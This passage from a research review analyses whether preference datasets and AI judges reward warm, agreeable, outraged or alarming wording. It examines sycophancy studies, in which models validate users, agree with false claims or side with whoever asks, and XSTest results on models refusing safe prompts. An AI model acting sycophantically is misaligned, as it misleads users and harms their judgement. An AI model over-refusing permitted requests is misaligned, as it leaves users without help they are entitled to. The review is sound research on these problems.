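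Reddit users therefore seem to reward both encouragement and criticism. These results are compatible, since readers could prefer either an encouraging story or a blunt warning to a bland reply. They are harder to reconcile with a general preference for positive feeling.

A second project measured friendliness and related traits more directly. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash read pairs of answers and pick the friendlier, the more confident, the longer and so on, for 40 traits in all. They then compared these picks with people's choices. For each trait they calculated a strength:

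strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI judge found that one answer had more of the trait. The other term, Cohen's kappa (κ), measures how much people's choices agree with the judge's picks beyond chance. It is 0 if people choose the answer with more of the trait half the time, and 1 if they always choose it.

On Arena, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), giving more examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). An enthusiastic tone scored 0.03, and friendliness and empathy each scored 0.02. A trait can score low because it matters little or because the answers rarely differ on it, so it helps to look at κ alone. The agreement rate in this setup is (1 + κ)/2, which gives these approximate win rates for pairs where the answers differ on the trait.

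| Answer with more of the trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | 53% | 62% | 71% |
| More empathetic | 54% | 64% | 73% |
| More enthusiastic | 59% | 56% | 73% |
| More polite | 51% | 63% | 71% |
| More casual language | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Longer | 58% | 64% | 68% |

The figures for casual language match Movva and colleagues' finding that Arena voters like informality and PRISM annotators don't. PRISM annotators did tend to choose friendly and empathetic answers, so they seem to dislike casualness rather than warmth.

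The figures for warmth are highest in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. But Findeis and colleagues did not hold length constant, and the longer answer in MultiPref won 68% of the time. Adding a sympathetic sentence makes an answer longer, as in the rice example, so some of the 71% for friendliness may reflect a preference for length.

### Experts, other annotators and AI judges

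In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of the roughly 10,000 pairs that Findeis and colleagues analysed. All favoured the same traits, but to different degrees. The strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For formal language, it was 0.10 and 0.11 for experts, 0.12 and 0.13 for non-experts and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo.

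Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may follow simpler rules of thumb than the experts do. If so, replacing people with an AI judge would strengthen the existing preferences for style. However, the annotators differed most on length, conciseness, structure, bold or italic text, and formality. For every other trait, including friendliness and empathy, the strengths differed by no more than 0.06. This is weak evidence that AI judges prefer warmth in particular more strongly.

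All of these results depend on the AI judge, Gemini, identifying the traits correctly. One member of the team labelled 100 pairs by hand for ten of the traits, and Gemini picked the same answer 86% of the time on average when both marked a difference. Agreement on factual correctness was only 61%. Gemini also tended to label the answers it judged more correct as better structured, longer and more confident. Factual correctness may therefore rank third on Arena partly because of a halo effect in Gemini's judgments.

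### A near-zero result

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found almost no preference for positive wording in HH-RLHF. The correlation between an answer's sentiment score and whether annotators chose it was about 0.017. If half the answers counted as positive, annotators would have chosen about 51% of the positive ones and 49% of the others. The correlation between polite expressions and being chosen was about −0.007. A separate emotion classifier labelled slightly more of the chosen texts as expressing joy or love, and slightly more of the rejected ones as expressing anger.

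The analysis was probably not very sensitive, because Oprea and Bâra seem to have scored whole conversations instead of just the replies being compared. HH-RLHF stores each choice as two copies of a conversation that differ in the chatbot's last reply. Their sample texts are full conversations, and the chosen texts average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, which is long for a single reply. If most of the text in each pair is identical, the two scores will be close even when one reply is much warmer than the other.

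Movva and colleagues' analysis avoids this problem because it uses the difference between the two answers. It also found no effect of affirmation and good wishes on HH-RLHF. Answers that gave substantive advice did better than brief, enthusiastic affirmations (+6 points), while answers that avoided expressing emotions or moral judgements did slightly worse (−5). So the near-zero result may be roughly right as an average, even if the original method would have missed a moderate effect.

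Oprea and Bâra point out that a feature with almost no effect by itself can still matter in combination with others. Warmth might help when a user is grieving and hurt when the user wants a recipe. Its average effect across all conversations could then be close to zero, even though a reward model could learn both patterns.

### Why the datasets disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the answers people compared. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, so they differed widely in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers that expressed different values in a fairly consistent style. If two answers have the same tone, an annotator's choice between them can't show which tone they prefer.

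The preferred tone also depends on the setting. PRISM encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where slang could easily seem disrespectful. Arena users ask for whatever they like, including jokes and role-play. Even within Arena, the preferred tone varies by task. Findeis and colleagues found that formal language helped answers to requests for CVs and cover letters (a strength of 0.14) but hurt answers to requests for professional emails (−0.08).

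Many annotators may also have no settled preference about tone. In *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from three things that can look like them in the data. People may pick an answer without having an opinion, form an opinion on the spot, or be swayed by how a researcher asks the question. If choices about tone partly arise in these ways, the datasets could disagree even if the same people made all the choices.

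Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. If they mix Arena with PRISM, part of the training data rewards informality and part penalises it. Movva and colleagues warn that these conflicting signals may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because standard training doesn't represent the disagreement explicitly.

### What the correlations leave open

Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did much worse in Community Alignment (−34 points). Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The correlation alone could be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism, even though 75% of the annotators described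 themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

A preference for warm wording could be misleading in the same way. A warm answer may win because readers enjoy the warmth, because the model that wrote it also gave better advice, or because it was the only answer in the pair that engaged with the request. Statistical controls help only with the explanations that researchers think of and can measure.

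Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem on another voting platform, which did not measure tone. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that an answer's assertiveness skews how many factual errors annotators think it contains. If warmth has a similar influence, researchers who use annotators' accuracy ratings to control for answer quality will remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. They could avoid this by using independent fact-checking, or by having people choose between two versions of the same answer, matched in length, that differ only in tone.

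A reward model can learn to score warmth even if warmth is only a spurious feature in these datasets. Movva and colleagues make this point about features in general.

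## Is a preference for warm wording the same thing as sycophancy?

Researchers who study sycophancy often count three things as signs of it: a friendly tone, validation of the user's feelings, and agreement with the user's claims. The three tend to occur together, and the warm but wrong answer about the leftover rice has all of them. But each can occur without the others, as in these replies to the same question.

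| Reply | Friendly? | Validates feelings? | Agrees the rice is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning, and thanks for checking first! That rice needs to go in the bin." | Yes | No | No |
| "Regret about wasted food is reasonable. Discard the rice." | No | Yes | No |
| "If it smells fine, it is safe. Reheat it until it steams." | No | No | Yes |

Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on the facts as well as the wording. The reply that calls the rice safe is not warmly worded, but it tells users what they hope to hear and could make a family ill. If the user had refrigerated the rice promptly, the same reply would have been reasonable advice rather than sycophancy.

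Praise is harder to classify. "Your family is lucky to have you looking after them", from the earlier warm answer, is friendly, but it is also a judgement that one forgotten pot of rice can't support. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) grades conversations on two separate scales, one for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and one for whether it acknowledges what the user has shared. Unearned praise counts against the model on the evidence scale, but only mildly if the recommendation would be the same without it.

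### Agreement in Anthropic's preference data

The idea that human feedback rewards sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, and agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". They then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices, as Chen and colleagues later did with Arena votes. Each feature counted as 1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they tied.

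The regression was Bayesian, meaning it started with an assumption about the effects and revised it using the data. The starting assumption was that each effect was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, which pulls the estimates somewhat toward zero.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No feature mattered much by itself, and even the strongest changed a reply's chance of winning only from 50% to roughly 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some of the team's checks. Truthfulness also helped a reply to win.

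Since the same regression included friendliness, empathy, politeness and optimism, pleasant wording probably doesn't account for the whole effect of agreement. It could still account for some of it, because any warmth that GPT-4 didn't detect might be counted as agreement. A more serious problem is that the regression doesn't distinguish good agreement from bad. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, a reply without meat agrees better with the user's preferences and should be preferred.

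Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs separately, using 266 misconceptions such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, they compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They selected the persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts using a reward model. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

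The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a bare correction gives the reader no reasons to weigh against a polished argument. Comparing the argument with an explained correction is fairer, and the explained correction was usually preferred.

The team also had five crowdworkers without internet access judge each pair, choosing between the agreeing reply and the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. But the workers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them. The experiment mainly shows how well people recognise a persuasive falsehood when they can't look anything up.

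### Flattery when there is no false claim

People who ask for personal advice often make no claim that can be checked. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) for these cases, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They call it social sycophancy when a model protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge.

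| Measure | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The reply validates the user's emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | The reply hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | The reply accepts the user's assumptions | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | The model tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not in the wrong | 48% | – |

The first three rows come from replies to 3,027 requests for advice, which GPT-4o labelled. The moral measure uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where other users had cleared the poster of blame, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. Of the four measures, this is the clearest test of agreement, because a model that clears both parties is siding with whoever asks.

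Validation is much closer to tone. Cheng and colleagues note that it can comfort some users and mislead others, so the 50-point gap between models and people doesn't necessarily mean that the models' extra validation is harmful. The human answers came largely from Reddit comments and advice columns, which may be blunter than a friend would be.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), applied similar measures to preference data. It compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM and the rest from two other datasets. Preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to suggest ways of coping when the user needed to change the situation.

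Cheng and colleagues class emotional validation and indirect language as expression, and their other two measures as content, so the preferences they detected were for how answers were expressed. This is some of the best evidence that a preference for certain wording can be mistaken for a preference for sycophancy, but the comparison did not control for length. Models also accept the user's framing about 90% of the time, so few pairs are likely to differ on it, and a real preference about framing would be hard to detect.

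Pulipaka and colleagues show that the validation measure can easily count sympathy as sycophancy. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same sympathetic opening and reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other sided with the user regardless. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all of the well-founded replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing scorer separated them much better, flagging 10% of the well-founded replies and 88% of the flattering ones. In a second test with more varied delivery, however, the framing scorer flagged at least 70% of the replies in every style, including the styles meant to be correct.

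Pulipaka and colleagues also had the model write 200 deliberately cold replies. The validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of these, but their AI judge rated 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. A developer who used the validation score to remove sycophancy would also remove deserved sympathy. These tests compare automatic scorers, not people's preferences, and a judge built to separate warmth from agreement naturally does well on them.

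Different measures of sycophancy can also move in different directions in the same model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the open model Tülu 3 before and after training on preference data. After training, the model gave up correct answers under user pressure less often (45% of the time, down from 51%), but agreed with users' stated opinions more often (92%, up from 85%). Its average on the ELEPHANT measures barely changed, at about 74%.

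### Being told you were right

Experiments on personal conflicts come closer to testing agreement itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or did not, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

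| Effect of sycophantic AI, in points on a seven-point scale | Reading about a conflict | Discussing one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, putting the situation right and changing one's own behaviour. Willingness to do this fell by a relative 28% among the readers and 10% among people discussing their own conflicts. The researchers measured intentions and did not follow up to see who apologised. People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

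The two kinds of reply differed mainly in their verdict, so tone alone probably doesn't explain why people felt more justified. The reading experiment also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and Cheng and colleagues report that the effects on people's judgement held across styles. But a human-sounding reply isn't necessarily warm, and a reply that takes someone's side probably sounds kinder than one that doesn't. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often. People could therefore have rated these replies higher in quality because of the verdict, the kindness or the narrower focus.

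The ratings don't show how often people would choose the sycophantic reply in a side-by-side comparison, because each person saw only one kind. The experiment with people's own conflicts also had no outside verdict on who was to blame, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been right.

### Agreement that users deserve

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. Their AI grader first labels a user's claim as, for example, valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A warmly worded correction should score low, so the scale measures agreement more than tone. The grader's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

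The team applied the grader to conversations from three preference datasets in which the user had made at least one claim. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agrees more | Tie | Preferred reply agrees less | Win rate of the more agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

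Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise the margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agrees more minus the share in which it agrees less. The margin was 10.6 points on HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Arena and 1.5 on Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in every dataset, which lowers these margins. Without ties, the preference for agreement is as strong on Arena as on HH-RLHF, but still very weak on Community Alignment.

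The margins also depend on what the user claimed. These are in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

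Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well, but not Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships. That figure may rest on only a little over 100 pairs, but even with the resulting margin of error of about 13 points, the preference would be unlikely to be due to chance. These claims resemble those in the experiments on personal conflicts, and Arena voters, like the participants in those experiments, often judge replies to their own messages.

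Agreement, like warmth, could become a spurious feature, even when it is deserved. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, the reply that agrees will usually be the accurate one, and a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the claim is false.

A developer can also confuse warmth with sycophancy in the instructions for an LLM judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user's position. For each value, the team trained one small Llama model on judgements that followed these rules and another on judgements that favoured the opposite value. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules that promoted the value and 36.9% with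 the opposing rules. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions.

### How much of it could be tone?

On Arena, the more agreeable reply wins 59% of the time, nine points above chance. Findeis and colleagues' figures imply that friendlier replies win about 53% of the time and more empathetic ones about 54%. Suppose voters don't care about agreement, and the more agreeable reply wins only because it tends to be friendlier. Even if it were the friendlier reply in every pair, we would expect it to win only about 53% of the time. By this rough estimate, friendliness or empathy alone would explain less than half of the nine-point advantage. More enthusiastic replies also win about 59% of the time, but enthusiasm could explain the whole advantage only if the more agreeable reply were nearly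 always the more enthusiastic one.

This estimate combines results from two AI graders and two samples. Warmth may also matter more in conversations where the user has made a claim, the only ones Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the preference for agreement on Arena isn't a taste for friendly wording. A taste for tone could, however, account for all of the preference for validation in *Social Sycophancy*.

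An experiment could separate these influences with eight versions of each reply, matched in length and covering every combination of friendly or neutral, validating or not, and agreeing or not. Pulipaka and colleagues' 50 pairs are a useful start because they keep the sympathetic opening constant and change the conclusion, but people would have to judge the replies. Some of the judges should be the users who wrote the original messages.

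The experiment would also need both true and false claims. If every claim is false, the agreeing reply is always the wrong one, and a liking for agreement can't be told apart from a failure to spot errors. With both kinds, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

log-odds that the agreeing reply wins = a + t if the claim is true, and a − t if it is false

where a is the value people put on agreement and t is the value they put on correctness. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 75% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The log-odds are then 1.10 and −0.41, so t is about 0.75 and a is about 0.35. These people choose the truth more often than not in both cases, but they also have a taste for agreement that would win 59% of comparisons if correctness played no part.

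The researchers would estimate the values of friendliness and validation from pairs of replies that differ in only one of them. Each comparison would need about 800 independent choices to detect a 55% preference with reasonable confidence. The researchers could also check whether t is smaller when both replies are friendly. If it were, friendly wording would be making people worse at noticing mistakes, which is a more serious problem than people liking friendly wording.

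## Does moral outrage, or other negative emotion, win or lose approval?

No published study seems to have measured moral outrage in preference data, or asked annotators to choose between a calm answer and an outraged one with the same substance. The nearest studies measure toxicity, angry or sarcastic tone, and inflammatory language, which only partly overlap with outrage. An answer that condemns rice companies for omitting a warning expresses outrage without being rude to the user, while an insult to the user can be toxic without expressing any moral view.

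Most of what researchers know about the appeal of outrage comes from social media, where people can reward a post by liking or sharing it.

### Moral and emotional words on Twitter

In the best-known study, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues counted words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, using a dictionary of moral words and one of emotional words. Words in both dictionaries, such as "hate", predicted sharing best. Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets, after the team controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers.

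This 20% covers positive and negative moral-emotional words together, so it isn't an effect of outrage alone. When Brady and colleagues analyzed the two kinds separately, the results varied by topic.

| Topic | Change in retweets per negative word | Change in retweets per positive word |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | +19% | +9% (borderline) |
| Same-sex marriage | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | +31% | +3% (not significant) |

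Angry tweets were shared more on climate change but less on same-sex marriage, where most of the tweets were celebratory. Sad tweets were shared less on all three topics, and disgust had no clear effect. People seem to have shared tweets that expressed whatever emotion was already common on the topic, rather than favoring anger in general.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that moral-emotional words affected sharing at all. They applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, and the words predicted more sharing in only two. In one of those two, the effect disappeared once they added the original study's controls. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. More of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five the letter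 count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. People don't share tweets because they contain these letters, so a correlation in a huge, messy dataset can be statistically significant without showing anything about people's motives.

The correlation has held up fairly well. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages, following a plan they had published in advance, and found 15% more sharing per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. Pooling correlations makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't rule out that something else about these messages led people to share them.

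Results also vary widely around the average. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word in tweets about COVID-19 research papers was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional wording spread widely on Chinese social media when a controversy centred on individuals' behaviour, but the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions govern.

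Approval may also teach people to express more outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for outraged posts were more likely to express outrage later, and two experiments with 240 people supported this. This resembles training a policy with a reward model, with likes in place of the score. But people also copied the norms of their networks, and feedback made less difference in ideologically extreme networks.

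### Why sharing a post differs from choosing an answer

A retweet count includes only the people who shared the post. Suppose 1,000 people read a calm post and 10 of them share it. If adding a moral-emotional word caused 12% more sharing, about 11 would share it. The count would be the same whether the other 989 liked the new wording, disliked it or didn't care. An annotator comparing two answers has to pick one, so people who dislike outrage affect the preference data as much as people who enjoy it.

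Sharing is also public, and it can show others which side someone is on. In the 2017 study, moral-emotional words increased sharing more among people with the same politics as the author than among the author's opponents, at least for gun control and climate change. An annotator usually chooses in private, so this reason for rewarding outrage mostly disappears. But annotators may still reward outrage that takes the user's side. If a user complains about a landlord, an answer that expresses outrage on the user's behalf could win for the same reasons that agreement does.

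Attention does not always mean approval. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* found that tweets by politicians, journalists and activists with more moral and moral-emotional words drew more hate speech in the replies.

### Anger and toxicity in AI preference data

On Chatbot Arena, "very negative" answers narrowly beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, but won only about 40% of comparisons with positive ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the lead over neutral answers to users asking for an insult ("Roast me"). They did not test this explanation, but it fits the fact that mildly negative answers beat neutral ones only 36% of the time. If voters liked negativity in general, a little of it should help too.

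Arena provides little evidence about whether outrage wins or loses approval. The "very negative" label would cover both an answer condemning a dishonest landlord and a joke at the user's expense, and the 54% falls to roughly 51% after the adjustment for model and formatting.

PRISM's conversations on contentious subjects are more informative. In them, Movva and colleagues found a 9-point advantage for neutral wording over inflammatory or partisan wording. This could reflect a dislike of heated language, but it could also reflect a preference for answers that engage with the subject without taking a side. Annotators seem to have wanted such answers, since they disliked both answers that declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points) and answers that asserted definite opinions (−8).

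A second analysis of PRISM, *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), found what looks like the opposite. It used Google's Perspective API, an automatic text classifier, to estimate the probability that each reply was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. PRISM participants had rated two to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the highest-rated reply counted as their choice.

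Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a rise of ten percentage points in a reply's toxicity estimate increased its odds of coming top by 10.7%. They get this figure by dividing the effect of a 100-point rise by ten. Applying their coefficient directly to a ten-point rise gives about 7.6%, which would raise an even chance to 52%. The effect came from conversations about controversial topics and was not significant in the others. However, replies with higher toxicity estimates received lower slider ratings on average.

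Both can be true if toxic replies divide people. Suppose a calm reply always gets 70 out of 100, while a blunt one gets 75 from 55% of readers and 30 from the rest. The blunt reply wins 55% of comparisons, though its average rating is only about 55. A reward model trained on the choices would learn to score it higher, because the choices don't record how much the other readers disliked it. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that pairwise training may miss important details in people's feedback.

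It is less clear that readers were rewarding rudeness. In a conversation about abortion or war, a reply that engages with the subject may use words that raise its toxicity estimate, while an evasive reply uses none. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM annotators disliked evasion, so higher toxicity estimates might reflect engagement. The two analyses also control for different things. Kyrychenko and colleagues held constant reasoning and nuance, the strongest predictors of a win. A neutral tone probably often comes with nuance, so some of its 9-point advantage may disappear under the same controls.

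Users who wrote more toxic messages rated toxic replies higher than other users did. They also received replies that were more toxic and, surprisingly, more compassionate. An angry user may get an angry reply and approve of it, so a chatbot personalised to that user could become steadily more hostile.

Oprea and Bâra found that the most extreme toxicity scores in HH-RLHF were more common among rejected texts than chosen ones, although the two groups overlapped heavily.

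Outrage is also hard to measure. Brady, Luo and colleagues found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023) that readers see more outrage in posts than the people who wrote them felt, especially readers who use social media to learn about politics. Some people asked to label outraged answers will probably see outrage in answers that are merely critical.

### How emotional wording changes models' moral judgements

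When LLM judges replace annotators, the judges' reactions to emotional wording also matter. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (April 2026), Saim and Jiang tested whether mentioning an emotion changes how a model judges an action.

The researchers took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, the positive version of one situation was "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and the negative version began with "Feeling sadness". Neither version added a reason for the emotion. Seven models then rated the acceptability of the original and both new versions from 1 to 7.

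A second test used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, arranged in groups of four. Two claims in each group were reasonable, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, and two were not, such as expecting it after cheating on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four and counted how often this changed which pair had the higher average rating.

| Who rated | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
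|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 | – |

Positive emotions generally made an action seem more acceptable and negative ones less so. Remorse, however, raised acceptability, presumably because it suggests that the person recognises a wrong. Relief often lowered it, perhaps because it suggests that the person expected trouble. Excluding these two emotions, negative emotions lowered acceptability on average in all seven models. Anger and disgust, the emotions closest to outrage, lowered acceptability.

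Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show these systematic shifts, but they studied only four people, too few to show how people in general respond. The human averages did rise slightly for both kinds of emotion, though only one of the four people followed the models' usual pattern. Remorse raised acceptability for all four, as it did for the models. The human shifts were also about as large as GPT-5.1's, so people differ most clearly from the smaller models.

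Several features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The instructions told models to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which comes close to asking them to change their ratings. Some of the rewrites also changed the substance of the claims. For example, "out of anger" adds a motive, which can reasonably affect a moral judgement. Finally, a model that rated the same claims twice might sometimes reverse their order by chance, especially if the original ratings were close. Saim and Jiang don't report how often this happens, so the share of reversals caused by the emotions is uncertain.

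Saim and Jiang draw on affect-as-information, but their experiment doesn't test it directly, because the emotion is the narrator's, not the judge's.

### What this could do to AI-labelled data

An LLM judge comparing two answers sees the same user message for both, so emotion in the message can affect the choice only by changing which answer seems right. Suppose a user writes, "Out of love, I read my teenage son's messages. Was I wrong?" A judge with Qwen-3-8B's bias might favour an answer that excuses the user, but switch to one that condemns the user if the message began "Out of anger". A policy trained on these choices could learn to decide moral questions partly by how users describe their feelings. Collecting more labels from the same judge wouldn't remove the bias.

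GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted by less than a quarter of a point, and developers now have stronger models, so the risk is probably greatest when a developer uses a small judge to save money. Even then, nobody has shown that these shifts affect choices between answers.

In *Outraged AI* (2025), four older models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reported much more negative emotion than people did after unfair allocations. These reports don't show that a model feels anything, but they suggest that a model judge might find an outraged answer about an injustice more fitting than people would. The low acceptability ratings for angry narrators could suggest the opposite, and neither experiment had models choose between calm and outraged answers.

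### Alarming words in harmless answers

A judge or reward model can also make the opposite mistake and penalise alarming words in a harmless answer. The plain answer about leftover rice needs the word "toxin" to explain why reheating won't help, while the warm but wrong answer doesn't mention one. In the original example's made-up scores, the plain answer led by 0.44 points, so a reward model that took off half a point for "toxin" would rank the dangerous advice higher.

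Researchers have mostly studied this mistake in chatbots that refuse safe requests, which they call over-refusal. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. They added 200 unsafe prompts so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. The researchers attributed such refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words.

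A reward model could learn this reaction from preference data. On HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. If "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests, the model can predict many of these choices by penalising answers that contain the word. It may then apply the same penalty to programming advice.

Adding Arena votes would instead discourage refusals, since answers that refused did 31 points worse there. But many of the refusals that voters rejected were correct. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. Mixing the two datasets might reduce over-refusal on average without teaching the model to tell a harmless use of "kill" from a dangerous one.

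People's judgements of harm are not very stable either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently, which changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It is hard to say whether a low score on such prompts is a mistake.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had 480 people evaluate different responses to potentially harmful requests. Partial help, meaning general information without actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The paper also found that five reward models and GPT-4o undervalued partial help when scoring the same kinds of response.

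## Do reward models score emotional wording for its own sake?

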